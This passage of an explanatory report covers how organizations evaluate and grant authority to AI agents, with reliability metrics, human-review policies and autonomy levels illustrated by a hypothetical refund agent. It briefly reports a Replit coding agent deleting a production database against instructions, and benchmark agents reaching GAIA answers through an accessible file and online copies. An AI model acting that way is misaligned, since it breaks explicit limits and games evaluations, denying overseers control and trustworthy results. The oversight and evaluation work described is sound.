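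In Jitterbit's survey, 35% of respondents named operating cost, second only to security. The News International also cites a 2026 IBM and Oxford Economics survey of 2,000 technology executives, in which 85% lacked an up-to-date view of their AI spending. Stopping a pilot over cost is right if a person has to check everything the agent does and the savings don't cover that work, but not if checking a tenth of the decisions would be enough. Teams can tell which applies only if the pilot measures how often the checks find an error.

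The benefit can also disappear if the surrounding work stays the same. The refund agent might reach a decision in ten seconds, but if the finance department still sends payments every Friday, customers will wait as long as before. A pilot that measured waiting times would show no improvement, even if the agent worked well. To test the agent's value, the retailer would have to change the payment schedule for both the pilot group and a comparison group handled by staff, so that it didn't credit the agent with the effect of faster payments.

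Deloitte found that 30% of organizations were redesigning key processes around AI, while 37% were using it with little or no change to the underlying process. According to The News International, a 2025 McKinsey survey found that top performers were nearly three times more likely to have redesigned their workflows. This suggests that redesign helps, but companies may also redesign a process because the AI has already proved useful. A fairer test would introduce the same system in comparable teams, with and without the redesign.

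### When users drop the tool

A system can also reach production and then go unused. Tech Edition's *Lenovo* reports that only half of pilots reach production, and that the intended users adopt only half of those systems. On those figures, a quarter of pilots lead to a system that people use.

Young cites data from ActivTrak, which sells work-monitoring software, on more than 120,000 workers. Of those who used AI, 82% kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% made it a consistent part of their work. In another ActivTrak analysis, 57% of users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 25 minutes of a 40-hour week. Time is a poor measure of value, though, because twenty minutes with a chatbot could replace two hours of work, and a refund agent that worked alone would take up none of its users' time.

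People sometimes have good reasons to drop a tool. A lawyer told Challapally and colleagues that her firm had paid $50,000 for contract-analysis software, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because its output was consistently better. If she was right, the firm lost only the money it had already spent, and it learned that a $20-a-month subscription did the job better. IDC finds that in other cases productivity gains fall short because employees lack training or fear the consequences of using AI. A good system may go to waste in those cases.

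As in shadow mode, the retailer can tell these cases apart by having reviewers check the disagreements. The agent needs work if the employees were usually right, but if the agent was usually right, the employees may need training or a clearer explanation of what will happen to their jobs. Low use also shrinks the sample. If employees open the suggestions for only 5% of the pilot's 4,200 requests, the retailer has 210 cases to judge, all chosen by the employees. To find out what the agent achieves when people use it, the retailer could assign a random half of the team to consult it on every request for a few weeks.

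## Measuring how reliably an agent works

Pilots usually report an average, such as the share of requests an agent handled correctly, which doesn't show how the agent fails. Suppose three refund agents each correctly handle 90% of partial refunds on bundled products, a difficult kind of request. The first fails whenever the customer used a discount code and never otherwise, so the retailer can send those requests to staff and leave the rest to the agent. The second fails at random, so the retailer can't tell in advance which requests to send to staff. The third also fails at random, and it occasionally deletes the customer's order history as well.

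*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a team at Princeton University, divides reliability into four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. *Consistency* is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and *robustness* is whether it still works when conditions change. *Predictability* is whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and *safety* is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

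Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability of working without failure. Measuring it this way requires agreement on what counts as a failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and the Princeton team argues that AI agents don't yet have these. This is true of an assistant that browses the web, but less so of the refund agent. The retailer knows which requests arrive and can define a wrong payment, so it can estimate a failure rate. The four dimensions help the retailer find out what kinds of failures make up that rate.

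### Succeeding every time

*pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of the same task. The Princeton team credits it to Yao and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, pass^k = *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

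The similarly named *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For the same agent, it is nearly 100%. This measure suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code, test them all and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit the retailer, who can't make eight payments and keep only the correct one.

*Outcome consistency* measures how far repeated runs agree:

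*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²,

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task *t*. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At 90%, the score is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

| Agent with a 90% average | pass^8 | pass@8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every request | 43% | About 100% | 0.64 |
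| Always succeeds on half the requests, 80% chance on the others | 58% | About 100% | 0.68 |
| Always succeeds on nine tenths, always fails on one tenth | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

Consistency matters to the retailer even though it decides each request only once, because customers with identical claims may compare their answers and fraudsters can resubmit a false claim. If the agent wrongly approves a certain false claim 10% of the time, someone who submits it from eight accounts has a 57% chance of being paid at least once.

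The consistency score can mislead, because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1. The score also tends to be too high when each task is run only a few times. With the five runs per task that the Princeton team used, an agent with a true success rate of 90% would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and one that succeeded half the time would score 0.20 instead of 0. The team also switched off the models' deliberate randomness where it could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than the results suggest.

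A second agent that checks the first is no substitute for consistency if both use the same model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which such agents tended to fail together. If the refund agent and its checker each get 10% of requests wrong, both will be wrong on 1% of requests when their errors are independent, but on 10% when they share every weakness.

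An agent can also reach the same result by different routes. *Trajectory consistency* compares the actions in each pair of runs, and its score is 1 minus the average difference between them. The Princeton team measures this difference in two ways. One compares the mix of action types. The other counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other and divides by the length of the longer one. Suppose the refund agent checks the order, checks the policy and pays, but on the next run checks the order, pays and then checks the policy. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Both runs may end in a correct refund, but in the second the agent checked the policy too late to prevent a wrong one.

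The tested agents showed a milder form of this pattern, choosing similar actions from run to run but varying the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

*Resource consistency* measures how much cost, time and other resources vary between runs of the same task. It equals e⁻ᵛ, where *v* is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. If a refund costs an average of 10 cents to process, with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score for cost is e⁻⁰·⁵, or 0.61. The full consistency score averages the outcome, trajectory and resource scores, so a refund agent that costs the same to run every time but pays different people scores too high.

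### Changed conditions

The robustness score divides the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.90. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests three kinds of change: tool faults, such as time-outs; new formats, such as a date written differently; and instructions rephrased the way real users type, with abbreviations and typos.

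Most agents scored nearly perfectly on faults and new formats, but many had trouble with rephrased instructions, such as those using "pls". The way the test handled faults may partly explain the difference. Software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. At those rates, only about 2% of calls would have returned a fault to the agent.

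The retailer could run a harder test by making the payment system time out just after a refund goes through, then checking whether the agent issues a second refund. It could also rewrite 100 old requests the way hurried customers might write them and compare the agent's decisions on the two versions.

### Knowing when it is likely to fail

To measure predictability, the Princeton team asked each agent after a task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. *Calibration* compares stated confidence with results:

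*P* = 1 − Σ (*n*_b/*N*) |*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|.

The formula sorts the *N* tasks into groups with similar confidence. In group *b*, *n*_b is the number of tasks, *ȳ*_b the share that succeeded and *c̄*_b the average confidence. If the agent is 80% confident about a group of tasks and succeeds at 80% of them, that group is perfectly calibrated.

*Discrimination* is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, measured by AUROC. The refund agent could be perfectly calibrated by giving every request 90% confidence and getting 90% right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and the retailer couldn't tell from the confidence scores which tenth to check. Discrimination matters more if the retailer wants to use confidence to route requests to staff.

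The overall predictability score is 1 minus the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. It is meant to capture both calibration and discrimination, but it can be high without any discrimination. An agent that always answers "90%" and succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.91. One that always answers "100%" gets a score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises when it solves more tasks, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

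### How bad the failures are

*Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules. *Harm severity*, despite its name, is higher for milder violations. It equals 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a violation, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The safety score combines them:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agent broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.60, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.96. Across all the models tested, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, which is a concern because the retailer plans to use AI for similar work.

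The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. The Princeton team leaves safety out of the average because good behavior on ordinary tasks would hide a rare catastrophe. It recommends treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks and otherwise breaks no rules would score 0.99, better than GPT-5.5. The score also weights the worst violation only four times as heavily as a minor one, while the retailer's $900,000 payout to fraudsters costs 18,000 times as much as its ordinary $50 mistake. The retailer should count severe violations separately and judge them against the hard blocks on its criteria sheet. Someone also has to check how violations are classified, because the Princeton team used a language model,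 GPT-4o, to find and grade them.

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the incident as an example of the gap between test results and real use. In an average success rate, the deletion would count as one failed task, the same as a misspelled button label.

The Princeton team argues that its metrics could have revealed the weakness before release, for example by rephrasing the ban on deletion to see whether the agent still obeyed. That would work if the agent ignored the ban fairly often. But a deletion that happens once in 10,000 runs would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing in 130 runs (26 tasks with five runs each). A test designed to tempt the agent, such as one where a database looks empty and blocks the task, would be more likely to reveal the problem.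 Still, it takes many runs without a failure to rule out a rare one, so it is safer not to give the agent permission to delete the database at all.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The Princeton team applied its metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It tested them on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team concluded that about two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

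The averages in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* seem to support this, although its accuracy and reliability scales are hard to compare. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six but still scores 0.69 for reliability, because it fails consistently and because the robustness score compares it only with its own poor results. An agent that always solved one particular task, always failed the others and correctly predicted each result could score a perfect 1.

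A fairer measure is how much of the remaining shortfall has disappeared. Compared with the least accurate agent, the most reliable one makes 70% fewer errors and is 58% closer to a perfect reliability score. The table compares older and newer models in the same way, using figures from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page and the matching page for GPT-5.5.

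| Models and benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability | Reduction in errors | Reduction in reliability shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 48% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 37% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 | 61% | 38% |
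| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 50% | 18% |

By this measure, reliability clearly lags on GAIA but nearly keeps pace in two of the three τ-bench comparisons. The Princeton team suggests that a narrow set of permitted actions makes consistent behavior easier. If so, the refund agent should resemble the τ-bench agents more than the GAIA agents. With only 26 tasks, however, a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

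The metrics in the overall score also vary by very different amounts. Between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84, consistency from 0.72 to 0.82, and robustness, which had little room to rise, from 0.92 to 0.94. Predictability, which partly reflects accuracy, therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement in the overall score.

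Calibration and compliance have clearly improved, but discrimination has not improved on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists AUROCs of 0.57, 0.72 and 0.63 for the three most accurate agents, compared with 0.73 for the least accurate. Newer agents estimate more accurately how often they fail, but on GAIA they are no better at identifying which answers are wrong. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2.

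On GAIA, the least and most accurate agents both score 0.84 for outcome consistency, and many of those in between score lower. This is partly because the measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, then returns to 0.64 when the success rate reaches 90%. A flat trend in consistency over two years can therefore hide real progress.

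The published scores have changed too. In the first version of the paper, a mistake in the formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results across runs, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. The team also closed routes through which agents could reach the GAIA answers, such as a file in a folder they had access to and copies online.

Earlier researchers found faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 52.8% on all 50 tasks to 71.8% on the 26, and its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident. The retailer would have the same problem if it tested its agent against old staff decisions.

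The final version added four newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that they continued the trend, with accuracy rising markedly and reliability rising less, and that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. For GPT-5.5, this depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a reliability score of 0.79 on GAIA. Matching the scores on each benchmark to the published averages gives 0.72 for the standard version of GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.5 was more reliable than that version.

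The Princeton team argues that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they fail. Some people regard reliability as a side effect of capability, because a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but the team replies that agents are still far from that point. This is a good reason to keep measuring the separate dimensions of reliability. The overall score, however, depends too much on its scale and weights to serve as a release criterion.

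### What teams do in practice

Few organizations seem to measure agents this closely. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about systems in pilot or production. Fifteen of the 20 teams used no formal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own benchmarks.

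Of the 31 people who answered the survey's question on evaluation methods, 74% said people check the agent's output (95% confidence interval about 57% to 86%). The paper's summary says that these systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% named a language model acting as judge. All the interviewed teams that used a model as judge combined it with human review. Some sent doubtful cases to experts and also checked a random sample of the confident ones, because they could not otherwise find out whether the judge was confident but wrong.

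Fewer teams (39%) compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. One team's agent had replaced a mix of staff procedures and older software that was hard to measure as a whole.

Teams also limit how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. Of 60 respondents, 68% reported at most ten steps, and 47% reported fewer than five. Such limits make sense if errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 61% chance of completing 50. But a step limit doesn't reduce the harm a single error can do, since the refund agent could look up an order, check the policy and pay the wrong person in three steps. Several interviewed teams addressed that risk, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it, or by making it work in an isolated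 copy of the system until its changes had passed automatic checks.

These percentages describe a particular group of developers. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional networks and recruited survey respondents on social media and at events linked to the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The main results leave out agents that organizations had abandoned, so the study cannot show that short workflows and human checks made the remaining agents succeed. The researchers advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Limits on steps may also have loosened since November 2025, as agents have become more capable.

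The interviewed teams, who worked in several fields, began with a small set of questions and expert-approved answers, then added cases from real use. The retailer could do the same with little extra work, because reviewers have already checked 4,200 of the agent's decisions from the pilot. It could pick 200 of the requests behind those decisions, including all the Spanish ones, and run each eight times in a copy of the payment system with fictitious accounts. The share of requests that the agent gets right all eight times is an estimate of pass^8. Reviewers could then look at the requests that the agent got right only some of the time, which a single run would have recorded as either successes or failures.

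## Matching an agent's authority to the evidence

If the refund agent gets a request right on some runs and wrong on others, the retailer can send requests of that kind to an employee. The quality of the retailer's refunds then depends on the agent, which requests employees see, and how well they handle them. An agent's *oversight policy* is the rule for which of its actions or results a person must review. The same agent can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so the retailer should test the agent and its human review together.

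*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to match an agent's authority to the evidence. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Most of the team works at the AI company Scale AI.

### Testing the agent and its review as one system

The organization first runs the agent on representative cases and records whether it succeeded and its stated confidence in each case. It then splits the cases at random into two sets. On the first set, it looks for the policy that reaches a target reliability with the least human oversight. For example, an employee might check every decision in which the agent's stated confidence is below 80%. The organization then freezes the policy and applies it to the second set. The policy passes only if the lower confidence bound for its reliability on that set meets the target. If it fails, the organization can't adjust the cut-off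 and try again on the same cases.

The second set matters because a cut-off that did best on one set of cases probably did so partly by luck. Across a range of targets, when Chatrath and colleagues aimed exactly at the target on the first set, only 46% of policies passed on the second. When they aimed five percentage points higher, 95% passed.

If the agent finishes its work before anyone reviews it, the reliability of the whole system is

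*R* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *a*ₕ,

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases, and *a*ₕ is the success rate of the reviewed ones. Suppose the refund agent decides 70% of requests alone and gets 98% of them right. Employees check the other 30% and reach the right decision 95% of the time, less than their usual 98% because these requests are harder than average. Then

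*R* = 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.971.

If the retailer used the agent and had staff check 600 of the 2,000 daily requests, there would be 58 mistakes a day, compared with 40 when staff decide everything. This would cut staff time from 67 hours a day to 15, but it would add 18 mistakes a day, more than the ten the retailer would accept in exchange for that saving.

The result depends heavily on whether the agent has low confidence in its wrong decisions. Suppose three agents each get 95% of requests right, which leaves 100 wrong per day, and each sends its 600 least confident decisions to employees.

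| How well confidence identifies mistakes | Mistakes among the 1,400 requests decided alone | Mistakes among the 600 reviewed | Total | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70 | 30 | 100 | 95.0% |
| Fairly well | 28 | 30 | 58 | 97.1% |
| Very well | 7 | 30 | 37 | 98.2% |

Only the last agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff. In the table, employees' success stays at 95% throughout. This is optimistic, because an agent that is better at identifying hard requests also sends more of them to employees. Chatrath and colleagues warn that reviewers' success can vary with the policy for this reason.

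If the retailer tested the last agent on 2,100 new requests, with employees reviewing their share, it would expect about 39 mistakes. The estimated accuracy would be 98.1%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 97.6%, so the policy would pass at a target of 97.5% but not at 98%.

### Sixteen agents and 750 clinical cases

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 agent systems that audited stored patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, answered "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "cannot tell", and stated its confidence. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off for each system on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. They set the target at 76% and assumed human reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

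| System | Accuracy alone, first set | Share reviewed | Reliability with review (lower bound) | Lowest reviewer success at which it would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% (76.4%) | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | Fails even with perfect reviewers |
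| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% (90.0%) | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. Its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5. At 2,000 cases a day, that would mean 192 extra reviews. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so an organization that chose an agent by its accuracy ranking would learn little about how much review the agent needed.

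GLM-5.2 failed despite being among the most accurate systems, and better reviewers could hardly have helped because its policy sent so few cases to people. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, and no cut-off that left any case unreviewed met the requirement on the first set. It formally passed only because people reviewed every case.

The shares in the table only approximate how much review each system needs. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. But Qwen's review share was 61.9% and MiniMax's was 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable cut-off overshot the target by 11 percentage points. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

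The 76% target is also very low, since it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. When the researchers raised it to 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases. They assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time. No agent was that accurate on the cases it kept, so letting agents decide cases alone lowered overall accuracy. The test therefore measures how much human work an agent can save for a given loss of accuracy, and provides no evidence that agents would improve the audits.

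The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time is the weakest part of the result, because no person reviewed any of these cases. GPT-5.6-Luna would have failed if reviewers had been right 88% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They suggest that organizations measure reviewers' success directly, or at least publish the lowest reviewer success rate at which a policy would still pass.

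Stored cases also work only for testing oversight in which a person reviews finished work. If an employee can correct the refund agent halfway through a request, the agent's later steps change, so the retailer has to test the policy live or in a simulation. The clinical test counted every wrong answer equally, but an organization using the method can add a separate limit on severe losses.

### Levels of autonomy

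Other schemes divide autonomy into levels and require more evidence for the higher ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role, which ranges from operator (directing the work) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (only watching it). On this view, the level is a design choice, so even a capable agent can be given little independence.

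*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) adapts these roles to agents that analyze satellite images after disasters. At the lowest level the agent finds images, at the second it drafts a flood map for an analyst to edit, and at the fourth it produces a finished map for approval. The agent has to pass a series of tests to move up a level, and it moves down a level if it fails. The first test uses standard tasks, including some that nobody could complete from the data, such as assessing damage under thick cloud. The second replays past emergencies with the images available at the time and compares the agent's maps with those that analysts delivered. Next, the agent runs in shadow mode during live events. Finally, its maps go through the emergency service's normal quality checks.

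Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only the two lowest levels of authority. They base this on 12 published benchmark studies. One repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks, and none measured calibration. In one study, GPT-4o chose the right tool at 68% of steps but correctly answered only 10% of questions about ordinary optical images. In another, the model that was most accurate on solvable tasks recognized only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while a different model recognized 90%. Many of these models are now out of date, and Angelidis and colleagues selected the studies instead of collecting all of them, so their point about missing evidence is stronger than any conclusion about what today's agents can do. No one had published a replay or shadow test of such an agent, so nobody could know whether it deserved the fourth level.

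*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) puts more weight on the controls around the agent. An organization rates 12 areas, such as identity, tool safety and human oversight, from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and reconstructable later). An agent that can cause serious harm must score at least 3 in the high-risk areas before it goes into production. A separate scale has five readiness levels, from a sandbox with no access to real systems, through agents that prepare actions for approval, to agents that carry out whole workflows.

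In Sure's main example, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment at a company that requires extra approval above $50,000. The payment system holds the payment until an approver signs. The company then replays the same request with the approval added, to confirm that it goes through. The design is sound because the limit works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. But the cases are invented, and Sure offers no evidence that agents rated 3 cause less harm than those rated 2.

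| Scheme | What an agent needs for more autonomy | Empirical support for the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatrath and colleagues | Lower bound for agent and review together meets a target | Confidence cut-offs tested on 375 new cases; the organization chooses the target |
| Angelidis and colleagues | Passes benchmark, replay, shadow and supervised stages | None; each emergency service sets its own |
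| Sure | Rating of 3 or 4 in high-risk areas | None; illustrative cases only |

Of the three schemes, only the confidence cut-offs have been tested empirically, and only on one kind of work. None of the schemes includes data on what happened after an organization gave an agent more authority. The retailer can borrow their structure but has to derive its thresholds from its own costs.

### A ladder for the refund agent

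The criteria sheet treats all refund decisions as a single permission. The retailer can instead grant separate permissions based on the action, the amount, and whether it can undo the result.

The retailer needs more evidence for larger refunds. A good agent gets 1% of requests wrong at $50 each, which costs an average of $0.50 per request. Suppose the retailer wants to stay within that average for refunds of every size, and assumes that each undeserved payment costs the most its size range allows. The acceptable failure rate, *p*, is then $0.50 divided by that maximum, so it falls as refunds get larger. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, the retailer needs about 3/*p* decisions without an undeserved payment.

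| Refund | Requests per day | Acceptable rate of undeserved payments | Clean decisions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 1,600 | 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| $50 to $500 | 380 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 days |
| $500 to $5,000 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |

These times assume that the agent sees every request, as it would in shadow mode, and makes no such mistake. Large refunds require the most evidence, but it accumulates slowest for them because they are rare. Employees can decide 20 large refunds a day in 40 minutes, at two minutes each, which is much better than waiting four years for a clean record.

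The retailer should let the agent pay small refunds before letting it refuse any. The retailer can cancel a mistaken payment during its 24-hour hold, but it can reverse a wrongful refusal only if it learns of the mistake.

| Level | What the agent may do without approval | What the retailer can undo | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Read the customer's own order and suggest a decision | Everything, since an employee decides | Results on stored requests; tests of the database restriction |
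| Small payments | Pay up to $50 after a 24-hour hold | Any payment still on hold | The agent and its review pass on new requests, and the live pilot meets the criteria sheet |
| Medium payments | Pay up to $500 after the same hold | Any payment still on hold | 3,000 clean decisions in this range, or a longer record if there are failures |
| Refusals | Refuse requests of up to $500 | The refusal, but not the loss of a customer who has left | Inspection of a random sample of items the agent wanted to refuse |
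| Reserved for employees | Nothing: employees approve refunds above $500, new bank details and exceptions to policy | Often very little | No record is long enough yet |

The payment system should enforce these limits. It should also limit total payments per customer and per day, so that a fraudster can't get around the limits by splitting one $5,000 claim into a hundred small ones.

Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, finds similar boundaries at large companies. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for electricity grid planning, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, a chain of 70 to 80 agents helps draft credit memos, but staff remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica cautions that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

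The retailer also decides in advance when to reduce the agent's authority. After any disclosure of customer data, the agent goes back to drafting until engineers find the cause. If audits show more mistakes on furniture, only furniture requests return to employees. If employees can't keep up with their reviews, the waiting requests stay unpaid, because nobody has tested the system without those reviews. When the agent gets a new model or tool, the retailer also has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

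Reducing authority should require much less evidence than extending it. Suppose a sound agent saves the retailer about $750 a day, while a faulty one would let fraudsters take $5,000 a day. As in the original release decision, the retailer should keep the agent at its present level only if the probability that it is sound exceeds 5,000 / (5,000 + 750), or 87%. A 13% probability of such a fault is therefore enough to reduce the agent's authority while someone investigates.

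A shortage of reviewers is a realistic problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 software engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named code review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In 47% of cases, the organization relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, although an agent may well miss the same mistakes in review that it missed while writing. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

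### How people extend authority in practice

Most people who give an agent more freedom do so without following a set series of steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

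Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when necessary. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

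The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic points out that some of the change may also reflect people adjusting the default settings to their taste. Even 750 sessions without a serious failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 250 sessions.

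More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had the help they needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

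The stakes in these data were mostly low. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, 73% seemed to have some human involvement and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers used. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where a developer can often restore an earlier version of the code. A retailer can't take back an email to a customer, so it shouldn't use programmers' habits to decide how much freedom to give its own agent.

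Companies may have become more cautious during 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents, the share whose organizations let agents put some code or system changes into production based on automated tests alone, or were working towards this within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

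The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organizations with such agents. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published in July, covers 157 enterprises and puts the figure at two thirds, which is consistent with the 75% if about one in ten had no agents. Random variation alone would rarely produce a drop of 19 percentage points in samples of this size. But the two surveys had different respondents, all VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the change may not hold for companies in general.

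The August sample included more people with the final say on AI purchases, but that can't explain the fall. In July, 88% of those people were willing to do without human approval, which was above average, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. In August, 61% of them were willing.

The 56% also overstates what agents were already allowed to do. It includes 32% who permitted such changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were still building towards permitting them. The answers reflect trust in the tests more than trust in an agent's record. Among August respondents whose organizations test agents before release, 61% said that at least one AI feature had passed testing in the previous year and then failed a customer. That is a good reason to involve a person, provided that the person would have caught the failure.

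### Learned judgment or habit

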